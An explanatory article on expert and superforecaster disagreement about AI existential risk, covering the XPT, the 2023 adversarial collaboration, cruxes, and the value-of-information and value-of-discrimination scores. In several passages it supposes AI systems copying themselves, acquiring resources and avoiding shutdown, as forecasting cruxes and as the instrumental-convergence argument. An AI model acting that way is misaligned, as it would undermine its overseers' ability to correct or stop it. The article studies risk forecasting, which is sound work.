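# Near-term evidence and worldview differences in disagreement about AI risk

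## The disagreement over AI risk and the idea of a crux

People who have studied artificial intelligence closely disagree about how likely it is to wipe out humanity or permanently wreck civilization. Some put the chance this century at about one in six, while others put it well below one in a hundred. The disagreement matters for policy because a government that believed the first group would act very differently from one that believed the second. The two groups' views have not obviously converged over time.

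The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was the most systematic early attempt to measure and narrow the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and the rest were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the plan as bringing the two groups together to talk, with prize money for accuracy, so that the experts' knowledge and the forecasters' skill would converge on good estimates. In most risk categories, the two groups' estimates did not converge.

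AI produced the widest split between experts and superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 (the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years) and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts' estimates were between five and six times as high for catastrophe and about eight times as high for extinction. Experts also gave higher odds than superforecasters on other routes to extinction, including nuclear war and engineered disease, which suggests that some of the gap comes from a general difference between the two groups, but the difference was much larger for AI. Neither side persuaded the other much, although the tournament rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments.

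The two groups were often closer on what AI would do in the next few years, though the agreement is rather loose in the example Rosenberg and colleagues give. Superforecasters expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. That five-year difference is real, but it is hard to see how it could account for an eightfold gap in their forecasts of extinction by 2100. Forecasting skill doesn't obviously favor one side either, since FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

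### Superforecasters, conditional forecasts and cruxes

The word "superforecaster" comes from work by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, and refers to people who stood out in forecasting contests. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a large contest in which teams put probabilities on geopolitical events. The winner, Tetlock and Mellers's own Good Judgment Project, beat the simple average of the crowd, partly by training its forecasters to avoid common errors of reasoning.

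Superforecasters have a strong record, but only on near-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, credits them with accuracy "over short time horizons", and in one comparison that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days. A question about 2100 stays open for more than seventy years. Tetlock has found that experts can beat simple extrapolation on some questions even 25 years out, though with much less accuracy than over two years, and nobody knows how far accuracy falls beyond that. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is therefore backed by a record on much shorter-term questions. The AI experts know the subject better but have no comparable forecasting record over any period, so credentials alone don't settle which group's estimate to believe.

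Another drawback of a question about 2100 is that the answer comes too late to help anyone deciding what to do now. Just before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described this as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Short-run questions resolve quickly and cleanly, but people can dispute whether they bear on the long-run danger, while long-run questions clearly bear on it but may take decades to resolve.

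Conditional forecasts are a way of joining the two. A conditional forecast is the probability that someone gives to one event on the assumption that another has happened. A forecaster might say that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 10%, but 25% if an AI system is found copying itself across the internet before 2030. Write U for the long-run question in dispute (the "ultimate question") and C for the short-run event. A consistent forecaster's numbers then have to satisfy

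P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C).

A person's forecast today is the average of the forecasts they would hold after seeing C and after not seeing it, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So if seeing C within the decade would raise their estimate, a decade without it must lower the estimate, at least a little.

A crux, as FRI uses the term, is a question whose answer would change someone's forecast on the ultimate question. Suppose Ana thinks a neighborhood restaurant has a 70% chance of still being open in five years, and Ben thinks it has a 20% chance. The restaurant's lease runs out next spring. Ana thinks the landlord is 90% likely to renew it, and her forecast would rise to 75% if he did and fall to 25% if he didn't. Ben has heard that the landlord wants to sell, so he gives renewal only a 20% chance, and his forecast would rise to 72% if the lease were renewed and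 fall to 7% if it weren't. The lease is a very good crux because most of their disagreement is about whether the landlord will renew it. Their forecasts are 50 points apart now, but would be 3 points apart if he renewed and 18 if he refused.

People also use "crux" more loosely, for anything that would change their minds dramatically if it happened. A fire that gutted the building would take both Ana's and Ben's forecasts to roughly zero. But if the chance of such a fire is one in a thousand, asking about it today is nearly useless for their argument. Multiplying each possible change in a forecast by its probability shows why. Ana expects news about the lease to move her forecast by about 9 points, and news of whether there is a fire to move it by less than a fifth of a point. Rosenberg and colleagues call events like the fire "red flags" and keep "crux" for questions that matter after this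 weighting.

The distinction matters in the AI debate because the events people mention first tend to be spectacular. An AI system that killed a million people in 2028 would presumably shake most skeptics' confidence. But if skeptics think such an event is almost impossible, they will learn almost nothing if it doesn't happen, and the disagreement will be about the same in 2030 as it was before. Red flags are still worth watching for, but they are a poor guide to whether a disagreement is likely to shrink.

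### Adversarial collaboration

To find out what would change people's minds, FRI borrowed a method from psychology called adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a test together and say beforehand which results would count against their views.

The term "adversarial collaboration" comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. *Adversarial Collaboration*, his lecture for the website Edge, traces the idea to a dispute with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, over the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment that he thought her theory could not explain, she would agree that the predicted result would contradict her, and the result would come out as he had predicted. Within minutes she would find a reason why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she tested his view. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because people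 become much cleverer at explaining a result once they know it.

Kahneman developed a formal protocol during a friendlier dispute about regret, and the best-known case followed soon after. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) addressed a disagreement about Linda, a fictional philosophy graduate who is outspoken and has a history of activism. Most people say that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig argued that the error disappears when people are asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description, and that where it had persisted, some people had read "and" as "or". Kahneman argued that people were judging by resemblance to a stereotype, and that clearer wording would not remove the error.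 They agreed on a less ambiguous phrase, "bank tellers and are active feminists" or something close to it, and Mellers collected the data as a neutral arbiter.

In the first experiment, the error appeared as strongly with the clearer phrase as with the ambiguous one, as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig then proposed a version without the unrelated "filler" item participants had also judged. The error vanished for the clearer phrase and persisted for the ambiguous one, as he had predicted at the start. Kahneman proposed a third version with more filler items, and the error appeared with both phrases. None of the three researchers had expected this pattern. In the published article, Kahneman wrote that the first and third experiments conclusively rejected the ambiguity explanation, while Hertwig wrote that it explained the second well. They had designed the tests together and accepted the same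 data but still disagreed, as they acknowledge on the article's first page.

They based their recommended rules on that experience. Each side should identify results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and should say in advance how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter records these predictions, so nobody can misremember them later, and keeps control of the data. Everyone accepts beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more. All of them sign the resulting article, with separate discussions if they still differ. The method's proponents presented it as new, but in an *Erratum* (2001) they apologized to Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had done much the same thing in 1988 to settle a dispute about goal-setting.

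Few researchers took up adversarial collaboration at first. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) recalls that Kahneman was still complaining in 2003 about how bitter unstructured scientific disputes were. Tetlock's circle at the University of Pennsylvania was largely responsible for the method's revival. *Keep your enemies close*, by Tetlock, the behavioral scientist Cory Clark and two co-authors, argued that social scientists have too much freedom to choose definitions that protect their favorite theories, and that their opponents should supply the missing discipline. Clark leads Penn's Adversarial Collaboration Project, which has reduced the method to stating each other's position fairly, agreeing in advance on a fair test that could change both sides' minds, and publishing together whatever the outcome. Tetlock also works with FRI, so it is unsurprising that the method spread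 from psychology experiments to forecasts of AI catastrophe.

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations whether their beliefs had changed. About 34% reported some change and 24% reported none; for the remaining 41% or so the answer was complicated. No one said that the results had favored the opponent's view over their own. Because these are self-reports from people who had finished or nearly finished a collaboration, they probably overstate, if anything, how well the method works. Kahneman expected few people to change their minds. He valued the method because it is less hostile than the usual exchange of critiques and because opponents push for the experiments that one would rather not run.

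Adversarial collaboration usually ends with an experiment, but no experiment can show this year whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100. The two sides can still look for cruxes together, using conditional forecasts to state in advance how much a particular event would change their estimates of the risk. Kahneman's experience with Treisman suggests that people may mispredict their own reactions. A skeptic may sincerely say that a certain discovery would raise her estimate tenfold, then find a reason not to raise it when the discovery arrives. She may also raise it more than she predicted if an event disturbs her more in life than it did on a questionnaire. Conditional forecasts are a useful record of how people expect to react, but they may not match how people will react.

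### Two explanations of the disagreement

After the tournament, critics suggested that the participants had failed to converge because they hadn't engaged properly. Alexander suspected that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. In a 2023 follow-up, partly meant to check this, FRI had 22 people who disagreed strongly spend eight weeks reading, arguing and forecasting. They ended up nearly as far apart as they began, and by their own forecasts, one of the best near-term cruxes they found would close only about 5% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues weighed several explanations, two of which have opposite implications for what near-term evidence can do.

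One possible explanation is that the two sides expect different things to happen in the next few years. Perhaps the worried group expects AI systems to start resisting human control by 2030 and the skeptics do not, but both would draw the same conclusion if it happened. The disagreement between Ana and Ben about the lease is of this kind. If this explanation is right, the two sides should give similar forecasts of catastrophe when asked to assume that the event has occurred, and the next few years will settle a good part of the argument.

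The other is that the sides start from different assumptions and so read the same events differently. In the restaurant example, suppose that Ben, like Ana, thinks renewal 90% likely, but believes that the owner can't run a business. Ben would go from 20% to 21% if the landlord renewed, and to 11% if not. Renewal, the most likely outcome, would leave them 54 points apart, slightly further than before. If the new lease came with a higher rent, Ana might take it as a sign that the landlord expected the restaurant to thrive, and Ben as another expense the owner couldn't cover. Kahneman noticed something similar in himself. He found that the positions he would not give up were preferences about methods and tastes in theories. He had held these since his early twenties, and they determined what he would accept as evidence.

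The two explanations can both be partly true, and some disagreements are hard to classify. Two people might expect the same events until 2030, interpret them the same way, and disagree only about what happens in 2050. In 2030, their disagreement would look much like a clash of assumptions, because no early event would have brought their views closer. Near-term questions can show that early events will not settle a disagreement, but showing why requires other evidence.

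The source of disagreement about AI risk matters to people who write scenarios about AI. A scenario set is a small group of described futures meant to cover the possibilities that matter to a decision. A signpost is an observable early event used to tell which of those futures is unfolding. Karger and colleagues give an example from 2015, when experts nominated three early warning signs for a future in which AI causes major upheaval in white-collar work by about 2040. The experts looked for signs that were closely tied to the outcome but only loosely tied to one another, so that each would add information. If people disagree about AI risk mainly because they expect different events, a scenario set that branches at such signposts can serve both camps, because they will be able to see which branch they are on and will agree about where it leads. If they disagree because of their assumptions,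 both camps can observe the same signpost, agree on which branch they have entered, and still expect different outcomes.

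## How the 2023 adversarial collaboration was run and how far opinions moved

In the XPT, people who disagreed about AI mostly argued by typing comments on an online platform, and they had dozens of other questions to get through. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, describes a typical unproductive exchange in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. An expert would say that a forecast was based on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. No moderator stepped in to find the source of their disagreement.

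FRI set up the 2023 study to provide that help, with one topic and a team of moderators. It ran from April 1 to May 31, and FRI published the results in March 2024. A peer-reviewed article, "Belief updating in AI-risk debates", appeared in the journal Risk Analysis in 2025. The 2024 version's subtitle was "Exploring the potential and pitfalls", and the article's is "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration", according to the reference list of *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of information discovery. The article is 17 pages long, while the 2024 version is more than a hundred and quotes the participants at length.

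### Recruitment

FRI drew the eleven skeptics from the XPT's participants. Each had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the researchers or other participants with good explanations and a cooperative manner. Nine were superforecasters. The other two came from the tournament's expert sample, which included both AI researchers and specialists in other risks.

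For the concerned group, FRI looked for people it expected to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. It then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, including people at the research organizations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several had good public records on short-run forecasts.

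"Skeptic" is a slightly misleading name, because many of the skeptics described themselves as worried about AI. One said that their side considered a 1% risk high.

In the ultimate question, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. A war that killed most people would not count if the survivors rebuilt within a few thousand years, so someone could give a very low forecast and still expect AI to do terrible damage.

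### Eight weeks of work

FRI first asked the skeptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of the skeptics also attended three one-hour question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

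Most of the discussion took place on an online forum. Moderators started threads on the main points of disagreement and intervened a few times when an exchange became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had an hour-long video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls and let a few pairs talk alone.

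FRI asked participants for 3 to 10 hours a week, or roughly 24 to 80 hours over the project, and paid them by the hour for up to 80 hours. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The extra reading and question sessions explain part of the difference, but the skeptics also chose to spend longer on their forecasts and explanations.

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and FRI also considered suggestions from AI experts in a parallel project. Every two weeks, staff picked about eleven promising ideas, turned them into forecasting questions, and asked for "flash" forecasts meant to take ten minutes each. This produced 33 questions. Staff then rewrote the best four with more rigorous rules and asked participants to spend about an hour on each.

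For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and their forecast of an existential catastrophe if it did. FRI used these numbers and each participant's overall forecast to calculate the forecast for the case where the event didn't happen. This saved time, but participants never directly said how their forecasts would change if an event didn't happen, which was the more likely outcome for most of the questions. The early stages also relied on the staff's judgment, so a strong crux could have been dropped between the 250 ideas and the 33 questions before anyone had made a forecast on it.

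### How far the forecasts moved

Rosenberg and colleagues report the following probabilities of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, as estimated at the start and end of the project.

| Group | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, start | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptic | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

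The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, and nearly all of the change came from the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one more raised theirs only to correct a typing error. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear which way the group moved.

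The study ran in April and May 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, when politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited this reaction. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now looked more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation.

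These three people account for most of the movement. The mean of the eleven-person group fell from 28.4% to 23.8%, a combined fall of about 51 percentage points, and their changes make up 38 of those points.

The discussions may still have had some effect. The participant who went from 21% to 18% wrote that they had hardly considered regulation in their original model, and two months of questions about AI, some of them about policy, could well have drawn their attention to this. Another concerned participant cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared, which sounds like something learned from an argument. A fifth moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that falls short of it, and might have been as worried as before, but about an outcome that the question didn't cover. The sixth gave no reason.

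Still, neither group persuaded the other of much, and the skeptics were persuaded even less than the concerned participants. Fifteen of the 22 changed their forecast for reasons other than the typing error. That is a larger share than the third or so who reported a change of belief in the survey by Isch and colleagues, but those scholars presumably meant something bigger than a skeptic's move of a few hundredths of a percentage point.

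### Points and ratios

FRI also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant said 32% and the median skeptic said 1%. Some of the original disagreement was therefore about whether anyone would survive. Skeptics thought that killing people in remote places would be very hard and that a disaster on this scale might still provoke a successful response.

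Rosenberg and colleagues describe these forecasts as closer together than the ones about existential catastrophe. The ratio between the two sides is smaller, at 32 to 1 compared with about 250 to 1 for existential catastrophe at the start of the project, but the gap in percentage points is larger, at 31 points instead of 25. Removing the requirement that nearly everyone die raised the skeptics' forecast about tenfold, but the concerned group's forecast started so much higher that a modest proportional increase added more percentage points.

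The XPT results are ambiguous in the same way. Karger told 80,000 Hours that during the tournament the AI experts' median forecast of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The difference in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' figure was still about ten times as high. He was reluctant to call this convergence.

Percentage points are the natural choice for anyone multiplying a probability by the lives at stake, but the ratio is a better guide to how differently two people see the world. Some participants thought that neither should matter much for policy. One skeptic wrote that the response to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should be the same as the response to a 25% chance. Karger has similarly suggested that people with very different forecasts might agree on a set of common-sense measures.

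### Whether the two sides understood each other

Scott Alexander and Peter McCluskey both doubted how well the XPT's participants knew the subject. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander quotes McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, who had the impression that he knew as much about AI risk as the subject experts he met in the tournament. McCluskey hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted he had been unprepared to explain why he thought AI was underrated, because he had mostly forgotten that smart people disagreed.

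Participants on both sides complained. Another participant said in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with substantial critiques of their view. The commenter also thought the platform wasn't designed for working through particular disagreements in depth.

The 2023 study tested some of this. At the end, FRI asked all the participants for the three best arguments on each side, and Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the answers and compared them. The skeptics' own case came to six points:

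- Many things would have to go wrong in a short time for humanity to be extinct by 2100.
- Killing everyone is hard.
- Theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples.
- There is too little evidence that AIs will want to harm large numbers of people.
- Humans will probably solve the problem of controlling AI.
- The year 2100 is too soon, even if dangerous AIs appear eventually.

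When the concerned participants described the skeptics' case, they covered the first three points and something close to the fifth. The grouped list didn't include the doubt about what AIs would want or the point about timing, though individual answers came closer to both. For example, one concerned participant wrote that there might be "no point in" killing everybody. People asked for the three best arguments may also leave out one they know well because they think it's weak.

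The concerned group's case also had six points. Survival would require many things to go right. Past frequencies are a poor guide to an unprecedented technology. AI progress is fast. AI systems with very different goals are likely to seek the same things along the way, such as resources and protection from being switched off ("instrumental convergence"). Nobody knows how to give AI systems reliably safe goals. Competition tempts companies to be careless.

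The skeptics reproduced five of these. They missed the first, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The omission is striking because the missing argument is the reverse of the first one on the skeptics' own list. Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant who gave it in the survey, though another had raised it with a skeptic during a call, so at least one skeptic had heard it.

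The skeptics named caution as one of the best arguments for concern much more often than the concerned participants did. The argument is that we should prepare for a terrible enough outcome even if it is unlikely. This is reasonable, but people who put the chance of catastrophe at 25% don't really need it. The skeptics may have been looking for a version of the case that would make sense to someone with their own forecasts.

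The summaries were good overall, though. One skeptic, whom FRI gave the alias Blake, wrote part of the concerned side's case as if Blake believed it, complaining of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness". So a failure to hear each other's arguments probably doesn't explain why the two sides ended up more than a hundredfold apart.

A deeper kind of misunderstanding is harder to rule out. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves judged how well the lists matched, and they acknowledge that understanding an argument may take more than being able to summarize it. They didn't ask participants during the project whether the other side understood them. When they asked for opinions of the other group, seven skeptics and six concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied, while one skeptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied, and some people complained of misunderstandings. Rosenberg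 and colleagues call the evidence against this explanation "strong" in their conclusion, but "moderate", the word they use in their executive summary, seems right.

The study answers Alexander's objection better than McCluskey's. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on this one subject, with reading chosen by people who believed the arguments, and their median rose by only 0.02 percentage points, which lack of exposure can't explain. But the concerned group consisted of safety researchers and well-informed generalists, which isn't quite the machine-learning expertise that McCluskey had found lacking. Technical knowledge was also uneven among the skeptics, and Blake admitted that a question about the price of computing power was completely outside their area of expertise. A person can summarize an argument accurately without being able to judge its technical premises.

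### What the choice of participants means for the result

FRI chose participants because they disagreed. That suits a study of what drives disagreement, but it means the gap between 25% and 0.1% doesn't measure how divided informed people are in general. FRI mostly left out people with forecasts between 1% and 10%, who may be the most likely to change their minds. The skeptics had also already taken part in the XPT, and FRI picked them because their forecasts there were below 1%. Since they had already debated the question without being convinced, a second round was unlikely to change many of their minds.

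The groups were small enough that one or two people changing their minds could shift a median by several points, since the median of eleven forecasts is just the sixth highest. Forecasts also varied widely within each group. The concerned participants began anywhere between 4% and 65%, and the ratio between the highest and lowest skeptics' forecasts was larger than the ratio between the two groups' medians. The study had no comparison group of people who made the same forecasts twice without talking to the other side, so the effect of the discussions can't be separated from the effect of the news.

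The concerned group came largely from one network, Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism community, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and in which worry about AI is common. Open Philanthropy also funded the study, recommended the skeptics' reading and supplied a speaker for the question sessions. Because of these ties, the study can't be faulted for leaving out the people who make the case for AI risk best. But people from one network tend to share assumptions and favorite arguments, and people outside it may worry about AI for different reasons. The skeptic group was also skewed, with nine superforecasters and at most two AI researchers. The study therefore compares specialists who are worried with generalists who aren't. It provides little evidence about AI researchers who think the danger is exaggerated, and a debate between them and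 the concerned group might have gone quite differently.

The unequal hours matter less than they seem to. If time spent with the other side's arguments changed minds, the skeptics, who put in more hours, should have moved the most, but they hardly moved. The concerned participants had less time to absorb the skeptics' case, however, so the collaboration was a weaker test of whether that case could persuade them. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) wonders whether the difference in hours reflects personality. The skeptics were better at meeting deadlines and answering emails, which suggests that they were more conscientious, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experience. FRI has also asked whether a future collaboration would do better with a smaller group that works well together, more time, and meetings in person.

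One commenter on FRI's summary thought the failure to convince the skeptics was itself informative. The commenter reasoned that if a long argument can't persuade smart people with excellent forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough to overcome the general rule that long arguments about the future are wrong. The commenter would have felt differently if the superforecasters had raised their estimates to even 1% or 2%. This is a fair point, but its strength depends on how far skill at short-run forecasting carries over to a question about 2100, which the two sides also disagree about.

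## How a question's value as a crux is measured

By the end of May 2023, FRI had forecasts on 37 candidate cruxes, which it evaluated with two scores. The value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their forecast on the ultimate question. The value of discrimination (VOD) is how much two people's disagreement should shrink or grow once both know the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues knew of no earlier project that had applied such scores to forecasting questions about AI, so they had no benchmark for a high or low score.

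Both scores need four probabilities from each person: P(U), P(C), P(U if C) and P(U if not C). Participants gave the first three, and FRI calculated the last one by rearranging the equation that a consistent forecaster's numbers have to satisfy:

P(U if not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U if C)) / P(not C)

Sometimes this gave an impossible answer. For example, someone might put catastrophe at 1%, an event at 10%, and catastrophe after that event at 50%, but the last two forecasts imply at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. FRI checked 647 sets of forecasts and asked people to revise the impossible ones. It dropped six sets that stayed impossible and seven that implied exactly 0% or 100%, which it took to be errors. These were only 2% of the total, though Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining sets may be consistent by luck.

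The check catches only gross contradictions. A participant at 25% who thinks an event is 60% likely, and would go to 30% if it happened, must be at 17.5% if it doesn't. If the participant had said 32% instead of 30%, the figure would be 14.5%. A careless two-point error in an answer that people gave in about ten minutes can therefore become a three-point error in the calculated figure.

### Value of information

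To measure the size of a change in someone's forecast, FRI uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability forecast is from another. For a new forecast p and an old forecast q, it is

D(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

with logarithms to base ten. It is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. The VOI of a question is the average divergence over its two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is:

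VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

The divergence D(p, q) can also be understood through the log score, which grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Someone who said 20% scores about −0.70 if the event happens and −0.10 if it doesn't, and a perfect score is zero. D(p, q) is how much better a person who now believes p expects to score by reporting p instead of the old forecast q. VOI is therefore how much a person expects to improve their log score on the ultimate question by learning the answer to the crux.

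Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down, and her forecast would rise to 28% if it did. If it didn't, her forecast would have to fall to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%. The divergence is 0.0080 for the move from 20% to 28% and 0.0027 for the move from 20% to 15.7%. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives a VOI of 0.0045.

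The base of the logarithm only sets the units, so changing it would not affect how the questions rank. With base two, Alice's VOI would be 0.015 bits.

### Percent of maximum

Since 0.0045 means little on its own, FRI compares it with the best score any question could get. The ideal question would reveal whether the catastrophe is going to happen, so its answer would send Alice's forecast to either 100% or 0%. The VOI of that question is the entropy of her forecast, a measure of how uncertain she is:

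maximum VOI = −P(U) × log P(U) − P(not U) × log P(not U)

The maximum score for someone at 20% is 0.217. Alice's crux scores 0.0045, so its percent of maximum (POM), as FRI calls it, is 2.08%. This would make it a fairly good crux by the study's standards, close to some of the concerned group's better questions.

The maximum VOI depends heavily on the starting forecast. It is about 0.24 for a person at 25% and about 0.0034 for a person at 0.1%, roughly seventy times smaller. A person at 0.1% is already almost sure what will happen, and even a perfect oracle would almost certainly confirm that expectation. Skeptics' raw VOI scores are therefore tiny on every question, so POM is the fairer way to compare the two groups.

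POM scores are also low for questions that most people would call important, so a score of 5% isn't necessarily poor. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, someone with a forecast of 25% considers an event 20% likely. The forecast would fall to about 6% if the event happened and rise to about 30% if it didn't, which gives a score of about 5%. For a skeptic with a forecast of 1%, a 20% chance of news that would more than triple the forecast gives a score of 9.5%.

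Red flags score badly because they are so unlikely. If someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% thinks an event is 1% likely, but would be certain of catastrophe if it happened, a question about that event scores only about 2.5% of the maximum possible for that person.

VOI doesn't measure which way a person would move, so a question can score very well in a group whose members draw opposite conclusions from it. The study included a question about whether the world economy would grow by 15% or more in some year before 2070, and two concerned participants, Vincent and Stella (both aliases), found it highly informative. Vincent gave a 60% chance of catastrophe if the growth occurred and 13.9% if it didn't, because he associated fast growth with powerful AI. Stella gave 1% if it occurred and 19.8% if it didn't, partly because the question counted only growth that humans controlled.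 Their answers give nearly the same POM, about 19% for Vincent and 18% for Stella.

### Value of discrimination

VOD compares the disagreement between two people today with the disagreement they should expect after the crux is settled. FRI measures disagreement by applying the divergence in both directions and adding the results. One part is how much Alice would gain in log score by switching to Bob's forecast if Bob were right, and the other is how much Bob would gain by switching to Alice's if Alice were right. The sum simplifies to

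J(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a) = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In other words, this measure of disagreement is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in odds, counted in powers of ten. The value of discrimination is then

VOD = J today − [w × J if C + (1 − w) × J if not C]

where w is a single probability of C for the pair. FRI gets w by taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which means multiplying the odds together and taking the square root. A positive VOD makes the question a convergent crux and a negative one makes it a divergent crux. The most a question can do is remove the whole disagreement, so the maximum VOD is J today, and POM is VOD as a share of that.

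The restaurant lease is nearly an ideal crux by this measure. Ana was at 70% and Ben at 20%. Ana thought the landlord was 90% likely to renew and Ben thought 20%, but they agreed fairly well about what either answer would mean. J is 0.485 today, and would be 0.002 if the landlord renews and 0.116 if he refuses. The geometric mean of their odds of renewal, 9 and 0.25, is 1.5, or a probability of 60%. At that probability, the expected disagreement is 0.048, about 90% lower than today. In the other version, where Ben also thinks renewal is 90% likely but believes the owner can't run a business, the VOD is slightly negative, at about −7% of the maximum.

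The best convergent crux in the 2023 study did much worse. It asked whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. FRI calculated POM for all 121 pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant, and the median pair was Blake, the skeptic, and a concerned participant with the alias Yael. Blake put the chance of a positive finding at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. The table shows how their disagreement would change.

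| | Today | If METR finds the abilities | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yael's forecast of catastrophe | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake's forecast of catastrophe | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Gap in odds, in powers of ten | 2.17 | 2.30 | 2.09 |
| J (the product of the two gaps, as probabilities) | 0.4928 | 0.6961 | 0.4010 |

Blake's 15% corresponds to odds of 0.176 and Yael's 31.5% to odds of 0.460. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.285, or a probability of 22.17%. The expected disagreement is therefore 0.2217 × 0.6961 + 0.7783 × 0.4010 = 0.4664, which is 0.0264 (5.35%) below today's 0.4928.

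This is the source of the study's claim that one of its best cruxes would close about 5% of the gap. But the 5.35% is a share of J, not of the gap in percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the gap between Blake and Yael would shrink from 22.7 points to 21.48 in expectation, a fall of 1.22 points. Weighting the gaps in the table by 22.17% and 77.83% gives 21.66 points instead, a fall of 1.04 points, or 4.6%. The reported fall seems to be 5.35% of 22.7. The slip is small and doesn't affect the study's conclusion.

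The two measures can differ more for other pairs. In one example from the same appendix, one person is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be built and puts the chance of doom at 60% whether or not it is built. The other person puts the chances of AGI and doom at 1% each, but would raise the chance of doom to 60% if AGI were built. J falls by about 40% in expectation, while the gap in percentage points falls by about 50%.

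### Logarithms or plain points

FRI used logarithms because many participants' estimates were moving at the low end of the scale. Rosenberg and colleagues think that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a change from 15% to 18%, which seems right, since the first person has doubled their estimate. But the logarithm alone doesn't rank the changes that way. The larger change is thirty times as big in percentage points, and its divergence is still nearly nine times as big (0.0015 compared with 0.00017). Dividing by the maximum reverses the order, because the smaller change is then worth 4.9% of the maximum and the larger one 0.8%.

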